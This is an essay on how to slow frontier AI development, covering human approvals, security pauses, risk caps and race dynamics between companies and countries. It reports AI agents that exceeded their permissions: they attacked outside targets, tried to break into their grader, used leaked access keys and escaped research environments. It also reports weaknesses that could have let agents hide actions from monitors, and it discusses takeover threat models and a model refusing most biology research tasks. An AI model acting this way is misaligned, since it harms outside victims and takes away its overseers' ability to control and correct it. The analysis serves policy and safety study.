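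If agents take over work that made up 90% of a project's time when people did everything, and do it 20 times as fast, the human part takes 10% of the original time and the agents' part takes 4.5%. The project then takes 14.5% of the original time, so it goes about 7 times as fast. If agents take over 99% of the work at the same speed, the project goes about 17 times as fast.

Suppose people must also approve the agents' work, and this takes 5% of the time the whole project used to take.

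| Share of work done by agents | Speed-up without approvals | Speed-up with approvals | With approvals, if agents needed no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 6.9 | 5.1 | 6.7 |
| 99% | 16.8 | 9.1 | 16.7 |
| 100% | 20 | 10 | 20 |

Approvals slow the work by less than a tenth when agents do half of it, but by nearly half when agents do 99%. A constant approval requirement therefore has little effect on a company that uses AI lightly, but slows it more as it automates its research. The requirement could weaken the feedback loop of AI improving AI without anyone having to decide which capability score is dangerous.

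The calculation assumes that the agents wait while people work. The company would lose less time if the agents could continue with something else, or if it hired more reviewers. The delay also depends heavily on what people have to approve. Clymer and colleagues cite a red line that international scientists proposed in 2024, under which no AI system should improve itself or another AI without explicit human approval and assistance. Research would hardly slow if a manager could satisfy this by signing off on each training run in an afternoon, but it would slow enormously if someone had to understand every experiment. Clymer and colleagues note that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear.

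Anthropic calls its bottleneck in human code review a textbook case of Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. An automated Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change for defects, and the company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. The reviewer is useful as an extra check, but a company that replaced human approval with it would remove a limit on the pace of development and, going by that estimate, miss most of the serious bugs.

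Security restrictions can slow research too. After the July attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It reviewed each job before letting it resume. According to Help Net Security, the stricter standards required substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays to frontier research. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring adds 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers.

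Under the same rules, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a suspicious action. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should pause the work. In that hour, an agent 20 times as fast as a person could do 20 hours of human work. To keep the same amount of unsupervised work between checks, a company would have to check faster agents more often.

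### Agents that exceeded their permissions

The agents in the July attack had permission to work on a hacking test. Amodei writes that they attacked outside targets unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to do, and tried to break into the system that graded them. The damage was small. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gives no calculation to support this judgement, but it is well documented that the agents went beyond what they were allowed to do.

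Amodei adds that similar but milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Claude models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. A company can make this kind of mistake without loosening any rule, because staff may wrongly believe that an environment is closed.

In September, it emerged that OpenAI agents gathering data from US government websites had gone beyond their tasks. They found developers' access keys on the Education Department's site, according to The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*. An agent permitted only to read a public website can gain much more authority if someone has left a key there.

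On 20 September, a configuration error gave one of OpenAI's research models limited internet access. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company had strengthened its security only weeks earlier, but the upgrades proved insufficient. OpenAI said it had contained the incident. According to the Press Trust of India, it stopped training its most capable models and paused evaluations and inference in which those models used tools. This pause covered a wider range of work than the one in August.

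OpenAI ended its September pause on 1 October, resuming reinforcement learning and internal inference after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. Some used previously unknown flaws to get out, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and barred internet access during training. It also said it had found no easy route to the internet that agents could have used while hiding from its monitors.

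That is some reassurance about the monitors, but it comes from OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several further weaknesses. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

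These incidents suggest that limits on authority are less dependable than limits on capability. A list of permissions sets out what a company intends an agent to do, but a model that is good at finding software flaws may be able to do more. Restrictions that contain one model could therefore fail to contain its successor. Running agents for shorter periods and in smaller groups helps somewhat, because they have less time and fewer partners to help them get around the restrictions.

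### Permissions that can change overnight

Even when limits on agents work, people can remove them quickly. *Externalization in LLM Agents* describes autonomy as a setting in the software around the model, which a company can adjust for each task or tool. A company that has restricted its agents already has the capable model, so it can lift the restrictions in an afternoon, whereas making up for a delayed training run takes months.

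If agents may work for only an hour at a time while their underlying models become able to work for weeks, an overhang of unused capability grows every month. A business might then switch off the checks because a competitor has done so, and many others could follow within days, before anyone has seen how agents behave when allowed to work for two or ten hours at a time.

Loosening the limits gradually would help. The Singapore Consensus recommends that agents earn autonomy by demonstrating reliability, with developers using performance data to decide when to relax approval requirements. Demonstrating that serious mistakes are rare takes a long time. To be 95% confident that an agent makes fewer than one such mistake in 100,000 irreversible actions, a company needs to observe about 300,000 of these actions without a serious mistake. The firm with 100 agents and 800 irreversible actions a day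 would need just over a year, and would arguably have to start again with each new model. A misaligned agent could also behave well until people stopped paying attention. Feng and colleagues also worry that such an agent could gradually persuade inattentive users to approve riskier actions.

A company can tighten an AI agent's permissions as quickly as it can loosen them. If a new model starts misbehaving, its developer can take away the tools involved the same day and leave the rest of the service running. This doesn't work for a model that people have downloaded, since they control its permissions.

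Limits on agents also preserve most of what people use AI for. A doctor could still ask the newest model about a diagnosis, and a programmer could still have it write code and review the changes afterward. In January 2026, a rule requiring a human check after every hour of work would have interrupted fewer than one in 1,000 turns in Claude Code. The share is probably higher now, and the longest turns may include some of the most valuable work. Even so, the typical user would lose much less from such a rule than from waiting several months to use the model at all.

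## Which quantity to slow for which risk

A limit can prevent only the harm that would come after it. Delaying a model's release could stop a terrorist from using it, but wouldn't stop an employee who already has access. One way to match limits to risks is to find the earliest stage at which each harm could occur or become hard to reverse, then see which limits act before that stage. METR notes, for example, that a system built around pre-release testing makes sense if most of the risk comes from malicious customers or mass adoption.

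### Where each harm begins

Biological misuse usually begins when an attacker gets access to a capable model, and most attackers get access when the model is publicly released. IFP cites research in which current models designed working viral genomes and did much better than human virologists on questions about troubleshooting laboratory procedures. An attacker would still need materials and equipment, so the authorities have another chance to intervene after release, but nobody can recall an engineered virus once it is spreading.

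Cyber misuse also begins with access, but the attacker may need only a computer. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that attackers can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt new technology. But victims can often restore their systems.

A takeover by misaligned AI could become hard to reverse as soon as a model starts doing the research that shapes its successors. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* says an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios in November that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. If a model could escape during training, only a limit on capability development would take effect in time. Concentration of power can also begin with internal use, because a few people then have a tool that nobody else has.

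Job loss begins last, when employers reorganise their work around AI. Kapoor and Narayanan expect this to be slow because it requires building products, changing how organisations work and dealing with regulation. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) reports that 88% of organisations in one survey used AI somewhere in their work in 2025, but that generative AI accounted for only 5.7% of working hours by August that year. Employers could therefore keep replacing workers for years using models they already have.

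Accidents can happen as soon as an agent is able to affect something outside its task, which in 2026 included agents still in testing.

The table shows what each limit would do if it applied alone and to all the leading companies.

| Risk | Slower capability development | Slower internal use | Slower public release | Less autonomy and authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Helps: more time to prepare defences | Does little: most attackers are outside the company | Helps: most attackers have no other access | Does little: a person can do the laboratory work |
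| Cyber misuse | Helps: more time to fix flaws | Does little: most attackers are outside the company | Helps for some months, may make it worse later: defenders go first, but fewer people prepare | Does little: attackers choose their own agents' permissions |
| Takeover by misaligned AI | Helps: more time to learn how to align stronger models | Helps: a misaligned model has less chance to shape its successor | Makes it worse: acts too late, and outsiders see less | Helps until agents can break out of their restrictions |
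| Concentration of power | Helps: institutions have time to adapt | Helps if it covers executives as well as researchers | Makes it worse: only insiders have the best model | Helps a little: leaders may exempt themselves |
| Rapid job loss | Does little at first: employers have yet to make full use of existing models | Does little: affects employers only through later models | Helps a little: older models stay on sale | Helps: people stay involved in the work |
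| Accidents by agents | Does little: existing agents already cause them | Helps: fewer powerful agents run inside companies | Does little: protects customers but not victims of internal agents | Helps: each agent can do less damage |

Slower capability development helps with four of the six risks, mainly because people and institutions can't speed up along with the technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imagines the last century happening ten times as fast. At that speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, the decision would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

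The AI Futures Project mentions finding economic solutions to job loss as one possible reason for pacing. But if companies slow research by moving compute to serving customers, AI labour becomes cheaper and employers may adopt it sooner. A government worried mainly about unemployment next year would do better to require human approval for certain kinds of work, although that would give up some productivity gains. Slowing research would matter more if it accelerated so much that new models could replace most office workers with little reorganisation.

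### Misuse now and misuse later

The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan that AI will affect jobs slowly, but he is much more worried about misuse. They say he argues that AI can acquire dangerous abilities its developers don't foresee, so governments may have to stop companies from selling some products altogether.

Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* summarises and criticises a more detailed plan by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They would track advanced chips, secure the weights of dangerous models and add safeguards against harmful requests. The reasoning behind such plans is that some people will certainly attempt mass attacks, and one success could kill thousands or even millions. On this view, releasing a dangerous model to help defenders is too risky, because the defenders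 have to succeed every time.

Toner accepts the danger but doubts that anyone can contain a given capability for long, because better algorithms keep making it cheaper to match. If efficiency keeps tripling every year, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $400,000 in five years. She compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch everyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

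She therefore treats the time between the first dangerous model and its spread as an "adaptation buffer". Delaying release lengthens the buffer, and so does forecasting new abilities earlier. Governments could use the time to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and help power companies secure their networks. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines this kind of work as reducing the expected harm from a capability that has spread to a given extent.

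The value of a delay depends on whether anyone uses the time to build resilience. If no one does, the delay only postpones an attack. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has a poor record of building resilience, because that work requires many agencies to cooperate and spend money, while restricting a company may take only one order from the president. They accept that restricting access might help in the short run, but think it would gain a few months at most.

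A delay can also leave people less prepared. The AI Futures Project writer judges that delaying release helps against misuse in the near term, has an unclear effect over roughly one to five years, and is probably bad after that. One danger, which Narayanan described, is that a strong model suddenly spreads among people who have had no practice with weaker ones. A future superintelligence might also invent the worst weapons, and today's defences against hackers and known viruses would then matter less than how well society had handled AI in general.

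The writer also considers keeping the public's models permanently far behind the best ones, so that defenders always have much better models than attackers. This might be the best way to prevent misuse in the near to medium term, and perhaps even in the long term. But every company would have to comply and give up a lot of revenue.

The writer thinks attackers probably have a bigger advantage in biology than in cyber. But refusing dangerous requests does less harm to defenders in biology, because most doctors and public health officials never need to know how to make a virus more contagious, whereas a security engineer needs to find the same flaws as a hacker. Overly broad refusals in biology still do harm, as Fable's block on most biology research tasks shows.

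Defenders in cybersecurity can also use a new model directly. Kapoor and Narayanan note that automated tools have for years been far better than people at finding some kinds of software flaw. Anyone could download these tools, yet they came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. The transition was still painful at times, and 15-year-olds brought down major websites. Hospitals, schools and small government agencies remain badly defended. A company can fix a software flaw in days, but developing a vaccine or building a national system for detecting outbreaks takes much longer.

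This suggests giving defenders a short head start in cybersecurity before wide release, and blocking a narrow set of model functions in biology for longer. Delaying the whole model for six months would be a poor substitute for the block, because the delay would end before most biological defences were ready and would deny everyone the harmless functions in the meantime. Kapoor and Narayanan might object that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, all of which governments can make harder to get. That is a good reason to restrict access to these as well as block the functions, but a weaker reason to drop the block, because models are getting better at supplying the practical skill.

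### Spreading power without spreading weapons

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a danger separate from takeover by AI. It recommends that many parties, within and across countries, keep access to frontier AI. *AI-enabled coups*, an online discussion of how a small group could seize power, suggests that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to stage a coup first in the country that leads in superhuman AI. Its author has also argued that one person taking over the world might be even worse than an AI doing so.

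People who share this fear see wide release as a safeguard, because journalists, opposition parties and rival companies could use the same model to detect or resist a plot. But access through a company's website is a fairly weak form of power. The company still controls the chips, can run far more copies than any customer and can cut customers off, as happened to everyone using Fable 5 in June. Downloadable weights would spread power more reliably, but the developer could never take them back from a terrorist.

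Rival developers also benefit from a release. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind US labs, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the leaders. Release accounts for only some of this advantage, since followers also gain from stolen secrets, published research and methods that others have already shown to work. Delaying releases would still reduce it, and ChinaTalk expects that this would probably preserve the US lead.

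Whether that is good depends on the risk. A lead gives the leader time for safety work but also helps it dominate everyone else, so someone worried about both a misaligned AI and a coup could see the same seven months as both helpful and harmful.

One way to narrow the gap between insiders and the public is to slow the insiders. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) suggests amending Amodei's proposed waiting period so that a company must make a model publicly available for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. This would both spread power and delay the feedback loop in AI research. It would do nothing to keep dangerous tools from attackers, and might push a company to release a model too early so that its researchers could start using it. If a reduced public version counted as a release, a company could keep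 for itself the dangerous abilities, including those most useful for a coup.

Some safeguards avoid the conflict because they don't require release. *AI-enabled coups* recommends checking models for hidden loyalty to particular people, watching what AI systems do inside the company, publishing how capable they are and preventing employees from tampering with training. These measures work against misaligned AI as well as human plotters, and they don't help terrorists. They may be a better first step than wide release for anyone who fears concentrated power and biological attacks about equally, but they only work if the people running the checks are independent of the people they are checking.

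### How the choice depends on the odds

Suppose three officials are considering two policies for a powerful new model. The first policy would delay public release by six months. The second would allow immediate release but make the company wait six months before using the model for AI research.

The numbers here are invented. The officials agree that the release delay would halve the chance of catastrophic misuse. They also agree that it would make a misaligned takeover 10% more likely, because fewer outsiders would see warning signs, and a seizure of power by a small group 50% more likely. The research delay, they agree, would make takeover and seizure each 20% less likely and leave the chance of misuse unchanged. They disagree only about how likely each catastrophe is without either policy.

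| Official | Misuse | AI takeover | Seizure of power | Release delay changes total risk by | Research delay changes total risk by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears misuse most | 4% | 1% | 0.5% | −1.65 points | −0.3 points |
| In between | 2% | 4% | 1% | −0.1 points | −1 point |
| Fears takeover most | 0.5% | 10% | 2% | +1.75 points | −2.4 points |

The official who fears misuse most should delay release, but the one who fears takeover most should not. For the official in between, delaying release barely changes the total risk, and would slightly increase it if the delay cut misuse by 40% instead of 50%. The research delay lowers the risk for all three, so they could agree on it without resolving their disagreement, if they thought the benefits were worth the lost progress.

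Adding up the percentages treats the three catastrophes as equally bad, but most people would consider permanent rule by an AI or a dictator far worse than a cyberattack that kills 10,000 people. Even the official who fears misuse most would see the release delay as harmful if they thought takeover and seizure were each more than about six times as bad as the misuse catastrophe. Someone who expects misuse to take the form of a pandemic that kills billions would give it much more weight.

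The AI Futures Project writer guesses that public release looks good given most people's beliefs and values, unless they focus narrowly on misuse over the next few weeks or months. The example supports this somewhat, but only because it assumes that delaying release makes takeover and seizure more likely. The size of those effects is much less certain than their direction, and even the direction depends on outsiders noticing the warning signs and acting on them.

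### Capping the risk itself

A regulator could avoid choosing a quantity by limiting risk directly and letting each company decide what to slow. The AI Futures Project considers this the best option if a government could do it well. Its example is a rule that each company must incur less than 1% existential risk per month. Existential risk is the risk that humans go extinct or permanently lose control of their future.

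The group derives the figure from an illustration. In it, independent assessors estimate that, at full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from fully automating coding to beating top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. They put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% at that speed, but think regulation could reduce it to about 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. Split among three companies, a 40% risk is roughly 1% per company per month. If all three ran at that limit for 18 months, the chance of at least one takeover would be about 42%.

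However, a monthly cap doesn't by itself limit the total risk. If the companies slowed down, so that the transition took 30 months, and ran at the same cap every month, the total risk would be about 60%. The regulator would have to lower the cap as the transition lengthened, or also limit the risk over the whole period. The group suggests a cap higher than 1% because the early months would probably be safer than the later ones, so the regulator would also have to stop companies from running at the cap every month.

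Even a 1% risk is very high by the standards of other industries. The group compares it with the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. Spread evenly over a month, a 1% risk is about 14,000 times that limit per hour, and the outcome would be much worse.

Assessors would need access like that of employees and would have to predict the risk for a specific future period, since nobody can wait for an existential catastrophe and investigate afterwards. They would have to judge:

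- how capable the company's next models are likely to be, and how likely they are to be misaligned
- whether the company's monitoring would catch a model that misbehaves
- whether the company has a plan for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, or for a model caught seeking unmonitored access to a data centre
- whether managers would actually follow those plans under commercial pressure

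They would also have to agree on what counts as a takeover. A billion deaths would be an unmistakable sign, but governments might have lost the ability to intervene long before then. An earlier sign, such as a chief executive no longer being able to switch off the company's own data centre, would be more useful but harder to define.

The regulator would then average the assessors' estimates, using the same weights for every company. If three equally weighted assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.5% and 3%, the average is just over 1.2% and the company must reduce its risk, even though two of the three think it is well within the limit. Such a disagreement would take a very long time to settle by experience, because a company with a true risk of 1% a month would have an 89% chance of getting through a year without a takeover.

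If the estimates were good, the cap would reward changes that simpler limits do not. Companies might agree to use algorithms that are ten times less efficient but safer, because this would lower each company's assessed risk. A company that caught a model trying to pass its goals to its successor would have a reason to stop using the model, rather than just do less research with it. Companies could also move quickly while the risk was low and slow down later, when the extra time would be more useful.

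The AI Futures Project explains why this would be hard to carry out. It would require competent assessors, and METR's existing reports on company risks contain no numerical estimates. Companies would press assessors to lower their figures. A monthly estimate for one company would also tend to miss harm caused through others, such as a rival stealing its model, and would do little to encourage safety research that takes years to produce results.

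A hostile government could also use the assessments to punish a company it disliked, since bias in an expert's judgement is very hard to prove. A fixed limit on research compute applies to every company in the same way, and a breach is easier to recognise. The group would therefore start with the simpler limits and introduce a risk cap only after more preparation.

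## What a company or country loses by slowing alone

A regulator's limit applies to every company at once, but a company that slows down by itself pays costs that its rivals don't.

### What each limit costs

A company that releases models more slowly than its competitors quickly loses revenue. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The best open-weight models are only about four months behind, so a company that held back every new model for that long would be selling something no better than what people can download for free. If all developers waited the same four months, their products would rank the same and most customers would have no reason to switch.

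A company that slows its research loses its lead, but the loss appears later because the company can still sell its finished models. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic warned in its stock-market prospectus that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. If each model helps to build the next, a company that loses its lead may struggle to regain it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement.

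Tighter agent permissions reduce productivity. As in the earlier example of Amdahl's law, human approvals slow work much more once agents do nearly all of it. An AI company that has automated most of its research would therefore lose far more productivity than an ordinary business that uses agents for some tasks.

Restricting what AI agents are permitted to do is probably the easiest limit for a business to adopt alone, because the business gets much of the benefit. For example, a firm protects its own money when it stops its agents from making large payments. Delaying the release of a dangerous model mostly protects people outside the company, though the developer also avoids blame for attacks. Slowing research is the hardest limit to justify commercially, because the company bears the whole loss while everyone shares the benefit of more time before dangerous AI arrives. That benefit may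 also disappear if a rival carries on.

Anthropic's choices in 2026 mostly fit this pattern. It held Mythos back from general release from February to June, though it could still use the model itself. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic's delays to its own research were much shorter. It delayed one pretraining run by at least six weeks, and it waits 14 days before using a new model to improve the next.

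*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the six-week delay very substantial in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. But Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days because other research continues. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate. Amodei and Lifland could both be right, since Anthropic might lose six weeks of sales of its next model without losing much research.

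The 14-day wait looks smaller but should slow AI more if Anthropic keeps applying it. Lifland's group predicts it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) still finds the wait hopelessly inadequate, comparing Anthropic to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

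Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, security and compliance teams, and more than 100 other employees are following, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). There is little evidence of what investors thought of the company's training delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. However, index funds had to buy the shares that day because the index provider MSCI was adding them to its global indexes.

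### Burning a lead or dropping out

Carlsmith distinguishes individual restraint, which one actor can practise alone, from collective restraint, in which several actors slow down because of an agreement or a common regulator. A company that is ahead can "burn a lead" by spending its extra time on safety without falling behind. It can also drop out of the race and accept that others will overtake it, perhaps publishing safety research for them to use.

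A company or country can slow down on its own without a rival's consent or a powerful body to enforce the slowdown. But a company with a three-month lead can delay by only three months before rivals catch up, and if it stops developing AI altogether, the remaining companies create the same danger. Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about restraining companies through national regulation, but more optimistic about that than about restraining countries. He thinks an AI company that might kill everyone should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. Restraint between countries is harder because no world government exists to enforce it, and creating one would bring its own dangers.

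Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In Carlsmith's terms, Anthropic had promised to drop out of the race if necessary, and now promises at most to burn a lead. According to *What's Happening Now*, the new policy also commits the company to transparency and to matching rivals' safety efforts.

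Anthropic's change to its pledge makes sense if a company that pauses alone only lets a more careless rival take the lead. Anthropic argued in June that a pause by one company would mostly hand leadership to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. But the old pledge would have mattered most when Anthropic was under pressure from close rivals, and the new version lets it continue in that situation. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic would never have to carry out a pause that depends on every rival joining, because one of them would always refuse.

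Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That sounds closer to the old pledge, but Anthropic itself would decide when this condition was met.

### When slowing depends on the other side

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Carlsmith thinks it may be more like a stag hunt, in which each side wants to slow down if it expects the other to.

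In his example, two countries are racing to build superintelligence. Each puts the chance of human extinction at 50% if it alone builds superintelligence, 60% if its rival gets there first, and 10% if neither rushes. In a payoff table, extinction scores 0 and survival in a world led by one's own country scores 100. If both countries slow down, the surviving world is worth the average of a world led by one's own country and one led by the rival. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first.

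| Value of a rival-led world | Both slow | Only own country races | Both race | Only rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 63 | 50 | 33 | 16 |
| 0 | 45 | 50 | 25 | 0 |

The first row is a stag hunt. If the rival slows, the country gets 63 by slowing and 50 by racing, so it should slow too. If the rival races, the country gets 16 by slowing and 33 by racing, so it should race. The second row is a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is better whatever the rival does, even though each country gets more if both slow (45) than if both race (25). The only difference between the rows is how bad each country thinks a world led by its rival would be. With these risks, the game is a stag hunt if a rival-led world is worth more than about 11.

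In the first row, the country should slow only if it thinks there is at least a 57% chance that its rival will too. Carlsmith warns that leaders who assume betrayal can bring it about. The table also assumes that both sides believe racing is dangerous. If a country put the risk of extinction at 10% whether or not anyone raced, it would get 63 from either a race or mutual restraint, so it would gain nothing by signing an agreement.

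### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September plan starts with a step that a company can take alone and ends with one that requires rival governments. The steps are:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators continuing, employee-like access. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress.
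3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step requires little slowing but could make the later steps easier, because a company that can check its rivals' behaviour has less reason to assume they are cheating. Some forms of coordination in the second step would need government support, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

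Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Two countries that slowed down but wasted the time would therefore have no reason to expect the risk to fall to the 10% in the payoff table.

He also ranks possible international agreements from easiest to hardest, as The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* reports. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release, possibly through a global standards body, would be harder. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder still, and an agreement to pause or substantially slow all AI development would be the hardest.

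Amodei argues that a speed limit would make AI much safer and that each side would lose little strategic advantage. He compares it to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but preserved each country's deterrent. The comparison works if both sides comply. But cheating would be more dangerous than hiding a few missiles, because a country that secretly used AI to speed up its research could turn a small advantage into a large one before anyone noticed.

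On 12 September, the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development within nine hours, Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Altman wrote that safety cases and monitoring have significant costs but that pacing would be well worth them. In June, OpenAI had argued that no single lab should decide the pace of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies in one country would set the rules for everyone while exempt from competition law. This is a serious problem with the second step, because an agreement to limit progress could also protect the leading companies from new competitors. A government could reduce the problem by setting the limits itself.

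Since October, oversight seems to have progressed more than efforts to limit speed. On 3 December, companies that had signed the White House's voluntary accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for board reviews by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of the commitments it lists would slow research. Three days earlier, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, but that was one company's proposal.

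### Opposition from Zuckerberg and Trump

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to Meta's delay of its Muse model. The delay shows that a company can hold back a product without an agreement. But it is weak evidence that companies would also slow their research, where a company that holds back loses its lead and a rival can cancel out the benefit.

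President Trump rejected the slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. His argument fits the second row of the payoff table, where second place is worth nothing. It is much less convincing if the winner has a 50% chance of causing human extinction, so the dispute is partly about how dangerous AI is.

### Whether slowing would let China catch up

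Amodei, who shares some of Trump's concern about China, argues that US companies should not slow down on their own while Chinese labs are free to advance, according to The Indian Express. He would first widen the US lead over the next three to five years by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment and by preventing model theft and distillation. That lead could later give both countries room to negotiate limits.

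Lifland would reverse this order by pausing first and negotiating afterwards. He thinks an early pause would also show China that the US is serious. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing. In a stag hunt, a visible pause might persuade the other side to slow too, but it uses up part of the lead. A wider lead would let the US wait longer for an agreement, but the measures used to gain it could make China less willing to sign one. The Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, has already described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve US dominance.

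In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the US has other ways to restrain China and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. He thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does, especially if one considers whether China could push the frontier forward after catching up.

Slower American research would also leave Chinese labs with less to copy. ChinaTalk's estimates suggest Chinese labs would be about twice as far behind if they could not follow US labs. Suppose the US lead is 6.5 months of progress and US labs halved their speed. If Chinese labs kept going at full speed, they would catch up in 13 months. If half their progress came from following US labs and that half slowed in proportion, they would move at three quarters of full speed and need 26 months.

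This reply weakens the China argument but doesn't defeat it. Chinese labs could keep copying existing US work for several months before the slowdown affected them, though they would have less left to copy as they got closer to the US. The reply is weaker the more their progress comes from their own research. A US government that cared only about its lead would also have a reason to keep new models secret and continue the research at full speed, which would deprive rivals of material to copy without making AI development safer.

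### Making companies share internal models

Another approach is to make winning the race less valuable. Under a proposal called internal model transparency, a company that starts using a model internally must also offer it to researchers at rival labs.

Suppose one lab has the best coding model and another has the best data for training AI scientists. Without the rule, the first lab can use its coding model to build a better AI scientist and overtake the second in its own field. The rule would let the second lab combine the same coding model with its better data and win. Each lab has less reason to spend heavily on automating AI research, because its rivals share the benefit. Labs might even wait for someone else to pay for it. Progress could slow without a regulator having to choose a speed or decide which models are safe.

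The rule could start in one country, since much of the race is between US companies. It would also make it harder for one company to monopolize the most powerful AI, and rivals' safety teams could look for faults the developer missed. China might agree to a wider version because followers gain most from it. But a regulator would have to decide which companies qualify, and stop developers from offering weakened versions or charging excessive prices. Companies would still want better coding models because customers pay for them.

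According to the proposal itself, the rule would probably speed up overall AI progress at first by helping lagging companies catch up. Suppose the best model at the leading company doubles that company's research speed, while three equally large rivals have models that make them 50% faster. If all four could use the leader's model, their combined research output would immediately rise by 23%. The rule would slow progress only if the companies then cut their investment in research automation by enough to outweigh this gain. Having more companies near the frontier would also make it harder to agree on a slowdown later.

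## What outsiders can observe and verify

In Carlsmith's stag hunt, a country should slow down only if it thinks its rival is at least 57% likely to slow down too. Inspections could give it that confidence when it doesn't trust its rival. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) points out that governments may be unable to reach an agreement on AI unless each can tell whether the others are complying. Rival companies also need a way to check each other's compliance.

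Large training runs need chips, electricity and buildings, and anyone can see a public release. But internal use and agents' permissions leave evidence mainly in records the company keeps.

### Chips, power and buildings

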